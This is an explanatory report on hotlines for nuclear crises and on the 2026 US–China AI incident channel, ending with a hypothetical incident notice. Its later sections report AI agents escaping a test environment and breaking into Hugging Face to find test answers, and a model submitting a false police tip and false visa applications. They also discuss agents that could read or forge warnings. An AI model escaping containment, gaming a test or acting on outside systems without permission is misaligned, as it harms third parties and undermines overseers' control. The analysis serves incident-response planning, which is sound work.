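The key proves which Puck sent a message but not who typed it. The password and hardware key are meant to confirm the user's identity. *Securing the Signal* (Steins, 2025) proposes adding a scan of the user's fingerprint, iris, face or voice, and rates iris scans as the hardest to misuse and voiceprints as the easiest. A government that adopts these scans should register several people, because its leader may be dead or injured when it needs the Puck.

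### Few parts and public plans

Each government would have to trust a device that its enemies also use. The designers address this by making the Puck simple enough to check and publishing everything about it, including the plans for the chip.

Ordinary computers are too complicated for anyone to check fully. The core of the Linux operating system contains tens of millions of lines of code. The Puck would use a much smaller core called seL4, with about 10,000 lines, whose developers have proved mathematically that the code meets its specification. Most software companies release a product and repair faults as they appear. That would not work for a hotline because, as one speaker put it at Stanford, "You send one packet every five years, but it had better get there."

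The Puck's processor would follow RISC-V, a public standard for the instructions a chip executes. Any country can use the standard to design a chip and have it made in a factory it trusts. The first Washington–Moscow hotline also used cipher machines that were not secret.

The designers' favourite precedent is the contest that produced AES. In the late 1990s NIST invited cryptographers from around the world to propose a new cipher and to attack each other's proposals in public. The National Security Agency reviewed the entries but did not compete. Two Belgians won, and AES became a global standard even though an American agency ran the contest.

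Chips are harder to trust than ciphers. Anyone can check a published cipher, but publishing a chip's design does not prove that the chip in a particular Puck matches it. A factory could add a hidden circuit, and the proof for seL4 holds only if the hardware works correctly. The designers therefore propose that **each government would build its own Pucks** from parts it trusts. Countries without a suitable factory could use a neutral one that outsiders can inspect. The project would also invite hackers to attack the prototype.

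Separate manufacture protects a government from tampering by the designers or its rivals, but not from the other side's carelessness. If spies got into Pakistan's Puck, they could read everything India sent to it. Building the devices separately also makes it harder to ensure that they work together. *Strengthening Nuclear Crisis Communications* (Steins, 2025) reports that participants in a November 2024 workshop in Washington warned that networks without common standards might not connect at all.

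The Stanford participants also noticed that a nuclear hotline would have hardly any users to report faults, which is how open-source software usually improves. Selling similar devices to the public would help, but criminals might buy them too. Regular tests are safer, and the designers propose a daily test message and rehearsals between senior officials, which would also give the leaders' staff some practice.

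### Jamming, and relays in other people's waters

An enemy can jam a radio link by transmitting noise on the same frequency. Commercial networks are easy targets because they use narrow, well-known bands. ROCCS would spread its traffic over several bands and use directional antennas, so a jammer would have to cover more frequencies and find the right position. No single band is enough. Very low frequencies, for example, get through after a nuclear explosion but carry little data.

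CATALINK's designers prefer to put its nodes on ships or platforms at sea, where they expect the least resistance from regulators and the best chance of surviving a war. Nodes on land would need permission from the local government, which could switch them off in a crisis, and nodes on aircraft would also face regulators.

Distance is a problem, though. At the high frequencies that carry the most data, two ships with antennas 30 metres above the water can reach each other from about 45 kilometres apart. A single chain from San Francisco to Shanghai would need more than 200 ships, and a mesh needs several chains. Balloons 20 kilometres up could reach each other from more than 1,000 kilometres apart, but someone would have to keep replacing them. The mesh in New Orleans covered a city, so it is little evidence that a mesh could cross an ocean.

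Satellites avoid most of these problems, and the Washington participants suggested studying constellations like Starlink as a model. But Starlink had a worldwide outage in 2025, so ROCCS would need satellites from several owners, or enough nodes on the surface to work without satellites.

Encryption would stop the owner of a hostile node from reading or altering a message, but the owner could still refuse to pass it on, so the Broker would need other routes. The owner might also learn something from the timing of messages. ROCCS would hide the timing by sending encrypted traffic constantly, so that an outsider could not pick out the real messages.

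A government could also seize a node, as China did with an American underwater drone in 2016. The designers want the member states to own and maintain ROCCS jointly. Joint ownership would give each state a reason to protect the system, but the states would also have to agree on every repair.

### One network or many separate lines

To connect all nine nuclear-armed states by two-party hotlines, governments would have to build another 28 lines. On a shared network, each state needs only one kind of terminal, and a leader can write to several others at once. But every pair still has to exchange keys, so either all 36 pairs would have to meet or all nine leaders would have to attend the same summit.

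Some of the London participants disliked the idea of a shared line because they feared that messages to several states at once would be confusing and that governments would misuse the line. A warning that reassures Pakistan might alarm China. The Institute for Security and Technology replies in *About CATALINK* that group messages are optional and that only the chosen recipients can read a message.

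This keeps messages private, but if each pair has its own key, India's Puck has to encrypt a separate copy for each recipient, and nothing guarantees that the copies match. A leader could promise restraint to one neighbour and threaten the other. Recipients would have to compare their copies, or the system would need a signature that covers one common text. A two-party line is probably better for an apology over a stray missile, and a group message is better for a ceasefire among three armies.

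South Korea, Japan and the United States activated a three-way hotline between their national security advisers in October 2023, only three months after announcing it, according to the Institute for Security and Technology. These allies had fewer reasons to distrust each other than India, Pakistan and China would.

### Persuading governments to use it

China and Russia may not want a device that a Californian workshop helped to design. The institute answers that experts from many countries contribute, that Switzerland and Germany pay for the work, and that anyone can read the prototype code online. Because of this concern, the Stanford group had suggested that countries without nuclear weapons lead the project, and named Germany, Brazil and South Africa among the candidates. In 2024 the Washington participants still advised the institute to involve Russian and Chinese engineers. Those engineers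 can already check the published code for backdoors, but they would have more reason to trust a design they had helped to create.

A better device also cannot make a leader talk. David Helvey, a former Pentagon official for the Indo-Pacific, told the Geneva workshop that even the most resilient military line will fail if one side hesitates to respond. According to Steins, China argued in a 2023 paper that broader security conditions should improve before communication does, a position Steins regards as stalling. Steins proposes that governments agree on voluntary rules, including a promise to answer at any hour.

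The designers also argue that CATALINK would be useful even if only a few states joined, which is sound, since two governments are enough for a conversation. Their claim that joining requires no concessions is less certain. Beijing already suspects that hotlines encourage American patrols near its coast, and a more reliable hotline would not remove that suspicion.

Leaders need to use a last-resort system often enough to feel comfortable with it, but some of the London participants thought that using it would itself send a political message. Daily tests by staff would help with both problems, because an ordinary message would then attract less attention.

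### What exists in 2026

The 2020 plan set aside $10–12 million for a prototype within a year, and $18–22 million for a two-year programme to build ROCCS. Engineers were to test 1,000 nodes around the world in the second year for $10 million. That is at most $10,000 per node, so most of the nodes would have had to travel on ships that were sailing anyway.

Progress has been much slower. The institute says it is developing prototypes of the Puck and ROCCS, and it has published code. An article with the European Leadership Network claimed that CATALINK had "gone beyond the conceptual stage" and was ready for the nuclear-armed states to evaluate. But in March 2026 the institute still called it a blueprint. Its list of CATALINK publications from December 2020 to December 2025 contains reports, articles and an animated film, but no field test results.

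The German foreign ministry began a new grant in July 2022, and in January 2025 the Institute for Security and Technology announced that Germany and Switzerland would support the project through 2027. *The CATALINK Brief*, which the institute published in May 2026, still lists the two countries as the project's funders.

Other governments have shown more interest in the goal than in the device. *Nuclear Crisis Communications* (Mishra, 2023) reports that in 2022 the United States, Britain and France said they were ready to work on "secure communication channels" among the capitals of the nuclear-weapon states. The Stockholm Initiative, a group of 16 states that promotes nuclear disarmament, has called for new and better hotlines. Sri Lanka and South Africa, which have no nuclear weapons, have warned that measures to reduce risk must not replace disarmament. The institute has briefed nuclear-armed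 states on CATALINK but does not name any that has agreed to adopt it.

The project's working group dates from October 2023. The Institute for Security and Technology's *IST Launches New Crisis Communications Resilience Working Group* (2023) lists two chairs and 24 members, including experts at institutes in Russia, India and Pakistan but not China. The group was to study the political obstacles and suggest rules for using hotlines. It does not appear to have published a report, but one member, Steins, wrote both of the 2025 reports, and the proposal for biometric checks drew on a conversation with another, Olamide Samuel. Two other members, Sahil Shah and the Russian researcher Dmitry Stefanovich, wrote an article urging Trump and Putin to make progress on arms control at their August 2025 meeting in Alaska.

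The dialogue on nuclear risks that China, Russia and the United States promised in November 2026 could be an opportunity to discuss such a hotline, although their declaration did not mention one. Two governments could start testing before ROCCS is built, because the Puck can send messages over the ordinary internet in peacetime. Each could make a few Pucks, exchange keys with the other and send test messages every day. This would cost little and would show whether they can run the system together before anyone pays for a fleet of relays.

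## How the United States and China came to agree on an AI incident channel

The United States and China announced a channel for AI incidents in September 2026, but did not describe any equipment for it. The announcement followed nearly three years of diplomacy in which their officials held only two formal meetings on AI. CATALINK's designers, by contrast, started with a device and are still looking for governments to adopt it.

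### Woodside, Geneva and Lima

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met at an estate in Woodside, California, on 15 November 2023. They agreed to resume military contact, which got most of the attention, and also agreed that their governments should talk about AI. Fudan University in Shanghai traces the later diplomacy to this meeting.

The first talks took six months to arrange and were held in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The two delegations were poorly matched. Two technology policy officials, Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department, led the American side. Yang Tao, head of the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese side. The Americans raised the risks of advanced systems and complained that China was misusing AI. The Chinese complained about American restrictions on their AI industry, which the Americans had already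 said they would not negotiate.

Afterwards the Americans called the talks "candid and constructive", and the Chinese called them "in-depth, professional, and constructive". Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* notes that the talks produced no joint statement, project or rules, but describes a calm discussion of AI safety as progress in itself. The two governments never held a second round.

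MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, blame the stall on who was in the delegations and recommend sending senior officials together with real technical experts. That can only be part of the explanation, since experts who could describe how a model fails still could not have lifted an export control. The American election that November also left little time for another attempt.

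Biden and Xi met for the last time in Lima on 16 November 2024 and agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, from the newsletter aisafetychina, credits the Geneva talks with a later agreement, presumably this one. The Lima statement was short and gave neither side a way to verify the other's compliance. It covered only the decision itself, so it did not rule out AI in the warning systems and intelligence reports that would inform that decision.

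### Two years without a meeting

Biden left office two months later, and Donald Trump's administration did not continue the dialogue. In its national AI plan, "Winning the Race", published in July 2025, the administration promised to counter Chinese influence in the international bodies that discuss AI rules. Three days later the Chinese premier, Li Qiang, proposed a new world organisation for cooperation on AI. Washington was trying to stay ahead of China and Beijing was looking for support from other countries, and neither goal required a direct line between the two governments.

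By the spring of 2026 the Trump administration wanted to talk with China about AI, probably because new AI models had become very good at finding security flaws in software. *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (2026), a commentary from the day before the two presidents met in Beijing, makes this case. Two American models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, had found flaws that human experts had missed for decades. Someone who finds such a flaw can repair it or use it to break in. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had warned that attackers could use AI against American banks on a large scale and had urged the banks to prepare.

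The commentary predicted that Chinese models would soon catch up. While only American companies had such models, an American official could see talks as a favour to a competitor. But once a Chinese model can break into an American bank, perhaps on the orders of a criminal in a third country, Washington has its own reason to want a warning from Beijing. The timing fits this explanation, but Trump may also have wanted agreements to announce in Beijing, and the two motives are hard to separate.

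### From Beijing to Manhattan

Before Trump's trip, journalists reported that the two governments planned to launch an official AI dialogue. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson said only that the two sides were discussing arrangements for the visit. Fudan University took this restraint as a sign that diplomats were working on the subject.

Trump visited China on 13–15 May 2026. Four days after he left, the Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said the two presidents had agreed that their governments would hold a dialogue on AI, according to gov.cn, the Chinese government's website. Bessent named talks on "AI protocols" as one of the summit's three most important achievements, along with those on trade and investment, aisafetychina reported.

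The governments then had to decide who would speak for them. *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, a June briefing from Asia Society, argues that neither government has a single institution that can test models, has authority over national security, understands industrial policy and takes part in diplomacy. The US government's model testers, for example, work for the Commerce Department, while its diplomats work for the State Department.

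Both presidents gave the job to their trade negotiators, Bessent and He Lifeng, the Chinese vice-premier responsible for economic policy. In July, Reuters reported that the talks would take place in September, before Xi's visit to Washington (Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026)).

Bessent and He met in Manhattan on Sunday 20 September for the eighth round of their trade consultations, and Bessent proposed a system for the two countries to alert each other to AI incidents. According to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026), the AI talks left out export controls on chips, so the complaint that had divided the delegations in Geneva did not hinder them again. Beijing did not immediately say whether it would accept. Bessent called the meeting "very successful" (CNA, *US Treasury chief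 says meeting with China on trade, AI 'very successful'*, 2026).

On 24 September a spokesman for China's commerce ministry called the talks the first AI dialogue under the trade consultation mechanism (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). The two governments had already met on AI in Geneva, but through diplomatic channels.

### The two texts of September

Xi was in the United States from 23 to 25 September. Late on the last evening, a Friday, the White House published a fact sheet called *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). The Chinese version followed on Saturday, in China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026). The passages on AI are three sentences long in each, and *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints them together:

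| | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| The dialogue | "established the U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "agree on the establishment of the China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Its purpose | To exchange views on "risks and benefits related to SI" | To exchange views on "risks and benefits related to AI" |
| The next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| The channel | "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |
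| The name | Both leaders agreed to say "super intelligence" | No mention of a new name |

The sentences on the channel are almost identical in the two texts. In both, the governments agree to establish it, so it did not yet exist. A "communication channel" could be a telephone line, a shared mailbox or a list of names, so the phrase commits them to less than "hotline" would. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that some people compared it to the Cold War "red telephone". Neither text defines an incident, and "bilateral" limits the channel to the two governments, although an incident could easily begin in a third country.

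The American text describes the dialogue as if it already existed, while the Chinese text describes it as if the two sides had just agreed to create it. The difference is small, because both texts refer to the "next" exchange, counting the Manhattan talks as the first.

The wording on the date gave the Americans slightly more freedom, because a meeting in October would have met the American deadline but not the Chinese one.

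The most visible difference between the White House and Chinese texts is the name for the technology. Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence" and had used "super intelligence" at the United Nations that month. The White House wrote that both leaders had agreed to use the new term, but the Chinese text uses "AI" throughout, and Xi was still saying "AI" in November.

The White House plainly uses "superintelligence" to mean AI in general, but researchers have long used the word for a system far more capable than any human. Less capable systems can also cause incidents, and a Chinese duty officer who took the American term literally might wonder whether a warning about an ordinary model belonged on the channel. An agreed one-sentence definition would settle this. According to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), Trump said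 in November that he and Xi had talked about superintelligence without going into what it meant.

Apart from the name for the technology, the two passages match so closely that officials probably negotiated the English wording together and let each side choose its own term. The channel appears low in the Chinese list, in the seventh of eight points, between cooperation against drugs and the arrival of two giant pandas in Atlanta. The promise of a military memorandum on crisis communication comes after the list, so the two governments treated the memorandum as a separate project.

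### Bessent's description and the Shenzhen meeting

Bessent gave the fullest public description of the channel on 10 November, at a gala of the National Committee on US–China Relations in New York. He said Trump had ordered the dialogue and described the channel as a way to give rapid warning, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November* (2026) reports that if one side's models are involved in a serious incident, that side should be able to alert the other promptly.

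The channel Bessent described covers warnings, much like the 1971 US–Soviet agreement on nuclear accidents. A government that sees strange activity in its banks and suspects an AI model from the other country would also want to ask about it, but his description doesn't make clear whether the channel allows such questions.

The threshold also seems to have shifted. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that the American proposal in September concerned incidents that count as national security threats. By November, Bessent was speaking of "serious" incidents. If a model froze payments at several banks for a day, the incident would be serious, but officials could argue for hours about whether it threatened national security.

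He also wanted the governments to use the dialogue to compare methods of testing advanced models before release and of "keeping human judgment firmly in command", and he wanted the talks to help "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). He expected the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen to take the dialogue further.

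Trump and Xi met there for an hour on 19 November. Xinhua reports that Xi called for more communication and coordination to guard against the security risks of AI and keep it under human control. Trump listed super intelligence with farm products and energy as areas for closer cooperation. The Chinese account does not mention the incident channel. BigGo Finance reported that the leaders had agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI, but the Chinese account does not mention such an agreement, and a single report on a financial news site is weak evidence for one.

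It is unclear whether the exchange due in November took place, who attended or what it settled. On 17 November EconoTimes described it as still to come. Bessent was due to travel to Shenzhen with Trump, so the two governments may have held it there, or may count the leaders' own conversation as the exchange. They were more open about trade. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry announced that the new Board of Trade had held its first meeting by video on 13 November. The leaders plan to meet in Miami in December, which gives them an early opportunity to report on the AI talks.

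### What is public and what is not

Most of what an official would need to know in order to use the channel is missing from the public statements:

| | What is public | What is not |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | Bessent and He led the September talks | Which office answers at each end, and whether anyone is there at night |
| Trigger | A "serious" incident involving a country's own models | How serious, and whether near misses and military systems count |
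| Reply | Bessent wants warnings to be prompt | Whether the recipient must confirm or answer, and how soon |
| Equipment | The channel will be "direct" | Whether it carries voice or text, and whether it uses an existing link |
| Companies | Nothing | Whether AI developers can start an alert or must answer questions |
| After an alert | Nothing | Who investigates, and whether anyone has to stop the system |
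| Start | The two sides have agreed to set it up | When it will open, and whether staff have tested it |

Governments have good reasons to keep some of this secret, since an attacker could use details such as which satellite carries the messages and which officer is on duty. But publishing a reply time or a definition of an incident would not create that risk. In 2015, the American and Chinese militaries published both a reply time and their rules for arranging calls.

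The lack of a link to companies could cause the most trouble. Private companies built both of the models that had worried Washington in the spring. If one of those models escapes its developer's control, the developer's engineers will know first, and the Treasury will have to hear from someone before it can warn Beijing.

In 1963 Washington and Moscow opened their hotline 71 days after signing an agreement that already included the technical details. By 5 December 2026, 71 days had also passed since the White House published its fact sheet, but the September texts correspond to an earlier stage, when the two sides had only decided that they wanted a line. The US–China cybercrime hotline is a closer precedent, and its details alone took about nine months to negotiate. At that pace, the AI channel would be ready around June 2027.

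### Why each government agreed

The United States gives up little by agreeing to the channel, which places no limits on American companies. The AI talks also did not cover chips. In return, the United States may learn early about an accident in the only other country whose models come close to its own. Berkowitz notes that Trump has described beating China as what matters most in AI, but that the agreement acknowledges China as a serious competitor.

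Chinese officials have given broader reasons. In May, Guo described the two countries as the leading AI powers, with a shared duty to improve how the world governs the technology. A channel between only these two countries supports China's claim to equal rank with the United States. On 23 October the foreign minister, Wang Yi, said that the two countries had the ability and the responsibility to keep AI under human control, and that they should discuss "globally applicable rules and standards" (Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026)). His ministry had already called the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI (The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026)).

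Beijing's usual objection to hotlines, that they encourage American patrols near its coast, is also weaker for an AI incident channel, because a warning about a model that has broken into a bank would not help those patrols. The objection would apply if an American military drone with faulty AI strayed towards a Chinese ship. This may be a reason to leave such cases to the military memorandum, although the public texts don't make that distinction.

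Both leaders also wanted calmer relations in general. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a think tank in Beijing, told the AP that the emphasis on working-level contact and crisis management suggested an effort to make the new stability "more durable and institutionalized" (ABC News). An arrangement that depends on two presidents liking each other will last only as long as both are in office, so officials have reason to build one that can continue after the presidents leave.

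### Doubts in Washington and Beijing

American officials worry about where the talks could lead. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science and technology adviser, wrote after the summit that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" and rejected "a globalist scheme of control" (Stan). The United States had also asked the G20 not to govern AI. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead, and he has repeatedly dismissed the idea that AI could threaten humanity (*China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026)).

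Wang hopes to write global rules for AI, which Kratsios wants to prevent. They don't have to settle this for the channel to work, because two governments can warn each other about a runaway model without agreeing on how to regulate models. Washington and Moscow likewise exchanged launch notices while disagreeing about most other issues. The disagreement is more of a danger to the dialogue, where American officials may treat a harmless proposal for a shared definition as the first step towards a treaty.

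MacCarthy and Schonander would avoid the danger by limiting what the dialogue covers. They want the two sides to exchange technical practices on cyberattacks, weapons-related misuse and unreliable systems, but not to negotiate anything. Export controls, open-source policy and Chinese access to American models would be left out. These limits would make the talks easier to hold and to keep on track. But an incident channel needs some negotiation, because both sides have to agree on who answers it and what counts as an incident.

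The subjects they would leave out are the ones some in China care about most. Chen, a commentator quoted by Asia Times, argued before the American midterm elections that the United States would not compromise on export controls or access to technology, and wanted "maximum political gain at minimum cost". Chen called Trump's friendliness a campaign tactic and expected Washington's strategy of containing China to become more obvious after the vote. Chen also suspected the Americans of using the talks to push through global rules that would keep other countries permanently behind. That suspicion is hard to reconcile with Kratsios's opposition to global rules of any kind.

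Events in the weeks after the election partly support Chen's prediction. Washington tightened its restrictions on advanced AI chips just before the Shenzhen meeting, as Chen would have expected. But Bessent made his case for the channel a week after the vote, and Trump was still asking for cooperation on superintelligence on 19 November, when he no longer had a campaign to win. The Americans seem to want both the chip controls and the channel.

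Placing the AI dialogue under the trade talks has made it easier to start, because Bessent and He already meet regularly and report to their presidents. It also ties the dialogue to the most contentious part of the relationship. The leaders' trade truce runs until 10 January 2027, according to Ng, and BigGo Finance reports that they agreed in Shenzhen to maintain it. If the truce breaks down, either side could protest by cancelling the next round of talks, and the AI channel could lapse along with the meetings where officials supervise it, as the cybercrime hotline seems to have done after 2017.

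## What a channel for AI emergencies would need

The United States and China have agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents but have published almost nothing about how it will work. They cannot simply copy a nuclear hotline or a cyber contact list, because a private company usually runs the AI system involved, and its staff may be either the first or the last to notice a problem.

### When the company finds out last

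In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. The models escaped their closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, looking for the answers to the test. The attack lasted from 9 to 13 July, according to Forlini's *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (2026). On 16 July Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), in which it blamed "an autonomous AI agent system" but could not name the system's owner. Five days later OpenAI announced that the models were its own, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Its staff had reportedly begun to see signs of the escape only on the weekend of 18–19 July. OpenAI later admitted that it had missed earlier warnings, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning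 signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

Tom's Hardware reports that OpenAI took ten days to notify Hugging Face. If the victim had been a Chinese ministry, it could have spent those ten days investigating an attack by an American system. American officials would have truthfully denied knowing about it, and the Chinese government would have had no reason to believe them.

Anthropic took much longer to report a less serious incident. On 18 July it had its model Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page was on a Philadelphia police site that collects tips about unsolved murders. The model entered "I may have information regarding this case" in the form and left the name and contact fields blank (Prokerala's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026)). The tip went to spam and never reached the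 police, who learned of it when Anthropic told them on 7 October, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

That was 81 days after the model sent the tip. But *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) reports that Anthropic did not discover the incidents it reported that week until late September. Even if it had phoned the police within an hour of discovering them, they would have heard more than two months late. A rule requiring prompt reporting would have shortened the delay by a week or two at most, and better monitoring could have prevented the rest.

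The incidents also included 20 false visa applications that a test model submitted to the State Department, 19 of them in August. The department processed none. A foreign government that received such applications from an American company's computers might well have suspected that someone was probing its systems.

### Speed, cause and imitation

A president can order a bomber to turn back, but only the engineers at the company running an AI model can switch it off in the company's data centre. If anyone can download the model, nobody can switch off every copy.

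AI agents also work quickly. The intruder at Hugging Face took about 17,600 actions, or two to three a minute on average, although most of them failed. An ordinary call on the US–China defence link requires 48 hours' notice, which is enough time for at least 7,000 more actions. In December 2026 CISA called for faster containment of such intrusions (Eddy, 2026, *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions*).

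The victim may be unable to tell what the intruder wants. Whenever the agent at Hugging Face issued a destructive command, it used a setting that simulates the command instead of running it. An employee took this as a sign that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". An investigator who didn't know about OpenAI's test could just as easily take the simulated deletions as preparation for sabotage.

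The company may not know the cause at first either. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), by the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, defines a "control incident" as one in which agents take significant actions that nobody instructed them to take and that break the operator's rules or controls. It excludes cases where an attacker directed the agents, for example through instructions hidden in text the agents read. The two look the same to the victim, and an engineer may need days of work on the logs to tell them apart.

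Finally, the AI system may interfere with the channel. NIST, NSA and CISA advise companies to assume that agents will often find and exploit security flaws. Agents with access to a company's email could read a warning before it goes out, or send a false one. They could send a false warning without planning to deceive anyone, since a model that fills in a police form at random could also fill in an incident channel's form if that form were on the open web.

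Officials should also be careful about using AI to handle the crisis. Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with Anthropic's models, but their safety filters blocked much of the work, so it switched to a Chinese model that it could run on its own computers. A duty officer who relies on a single model for translation could also find that its filters block the work, or that it is the model under suspicion.

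### Three designs

The simplest published proposal is a hotline. In 2024 Ruhl suggested either a new line for AI accidents or an explicit agreement to discuss them on the existing ones, covering both civilian and military systems. The 1971 US–Soviet agreement included notice of missile launches, and an AI agreement could similarly include notice of major training runs and new military systems. Ruhl pointed out that American companies already had to give their own government such warnings, but in January 2025 Trump revoked the Biden order that required them.

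In the newsletter Logogram, Elmgren and Koh propose a narrower channel that would carry technical facts between civilian agencies. Staff would use it regularly so that it works in an emergency. On the American side they suggest the State Department, supported by the Commerce Department's model testers, then called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). On the Chinese side they suggest the foreign ministry and the Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates AI. They would divide messages into three tiers, drawing on distinctions made by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. The Forum separates the continuous exchange of safety knowledge from formal reports of a particular incident in its slides for NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026).

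The third proposal, from Godek and Elmgren's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, is a standing dialogue modeled on the two militaries' maritime agreement. A coordinating group would oversee several subgroups, which would agree on definitions, exchange information, write the notification procedures and review incidents.

| | Ruhl's hotline | Elmgren and Koh's channel | Godek and Elmgren's dialogue |
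|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Civilian and military accidents, plus advance notices | Malfunction, misuse, theft by third parties and loss of control, but not blame or intelligence | Definitions, routine exchange, notification procedures and reviews |
| Staffing | Leaders and officers | Diplomats and technical agencies | Appointed representatives, technical officials, cyber specialists |
| Trigger | An accident that may look hostile or needs joint action | Danger to life or property that calls for an urgent, large-scale response | For the dialogue to decide |
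| Companies | No direct link | Through the American model testers, who have agreements with the main developers | Industry representatives in the subgroups |

Elmgren helped write both of the later proposals, and they complement each other. The channel could deliver the warnings, and the dialogue could maintain the rules and review what went wrong. But China could call off the dialogue's meetings in protest, so the agreement should state that the duty officers keep working even if the meetings stop.

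Elmgren and Koh set their emergency threshold too high to be the only one. The break-in at Hugging Face did not obviously endanger life or call for a large-scale response, yet it is the kind of event that one government would want the other to explain. Ruhl's hotline could carry that explanation, but a leader would first have to get it from technical staff.

### A channel without a process

Asia Society argues that support from the two presidents, without capable agencies under them, "produces a channel rather than a process". Its briefing calls this problem the expertise–authority gap, meaning that the people who understand the models well enough are not the ones who can give orders.

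If Beijing warned Washington that an American model was inside a Chinese bank's computer systems, the Commerce Department's model testers would know which engineers to phone, because OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Google and xAI all let them evaluate advanced models. But the arrangements are voluntary, and the testers cannot order a company to stop anything. Their own position has also been insecure. In April 2026 the White House pushed out their new director after four days, and in June officials reportedly told them to pause publication of their evaluations.

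China's foreign ministry would probably receive an American warning, but it lacks the rank to direct the agencies that would have to act on it. The Cyberspace Administration has more technical staff, and Asia Society expects its assessments of AI threats to reach the top leadership quickly. This is a good reason to consider Elmgren and Koh's alternative, in which the Cyberspace Administration would lead on the Chinese side.

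Both governments have started to plan. China's national emergency plan of 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (Zhang and Kodama, 2025) compares AI developers' safety policies with the four phases of China's emergency system and finds that the policies correspond to prevention and monitoring, the phases before an emergency begins. In its report on a 2025 round table in Athens, The Future Society (2026) found that response capacity "exists on paper only".

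Elmgren and Koh argue that waiting for better domestic reporting may take too long, and they are right about a channel that only carries warnings. To pass on three server addresses, Washington and Beijing need only a duty officer, an engineer and an up-to-date phone list, though agreeing on which models are safe to release would require strong agencies. The gap matters more once the warning has arrived and somebody has to act on it.

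### One night, hour by hour

In the following hypothetical case, which begins much like the OpenAI breach, the channel is open. The State Department and the Chinese foreign ministry each have a duty officer, and engineers are on call for both.

At 02:10 on a winter Saturday in Washington, which is 15:10 in Beijing, an alert wakes an engineer at an American AI company. Agents in a security test have been sending traffic outside the test environment. She stops the test at 02:20. Because the model runs on the company's own computers, the agents can no longer choose new actions, but programs they left on other machines can keep running. By 02:50 she finds that the agents used stolen passwords and a rented server in Singapore to enter three servers in Ningbo, which belong to a firm whose software schedules the cranes at a container port.

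The company's head of security phones the State Department. The duty officer hangs up and calls back on the company's registered number, so that nobody can set off an international alarm with a cloned voice. A government engineer joins the call and asks whether the agents have stopped, which addresses they reached and how the company knows. The incident fits a category the two governments agreed on, so the officer may send a first notice without asking anyone. Meanwhile, a colleague wakes a senior official who can speak for the government.

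At 03:20 the officer sends this notice over the channel's dedicated link. The times are in UTC, five hours ahead of Washington, so that neither side has to convert the other's local time.

| Field | Text |
|---|---|
| Number and time | US-014, Saturday, 08:20 UTC |
| Type | First notice of an AI incident. Confirm receipt within 15 minutes. |
| What happened | AI agents run by an American company entered computers in China without permission. |
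| Where | Three servers at a port software firm in Ningbo, addresses attached |
| When | First entry at 05:40 UTC. The company stopped the agents at 07:20 UTC. |
| Still active? | The agents are not. Programs they left behind may be. |
| Cause | Not yet known |
| Source | The company's logs. Nobody has examined the servers themselves. |
| How to check | Your logs should show logins from the attached Singapore address at 05:40, 05:52 and 06:31 UTC. |
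| Request | If your logs match, disconnect the three servers and preserve the evidence on them. |
| Others informed | Singapore, at the same time |
| Next message | By 10:20 UTC, even if there is no news |

A digital signature shows that the notice came from the State Department's terminal. Chinese officials check the signature with a key they collected in person when the two governments set up the channel.

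The officer writes "not yet known" because nobody has ruled out that an outsider gave the agents instructions. Calling the break-in an accident would sound more reassuring, but if that proved wrong, Beijing would have reason to doubt every later notice.

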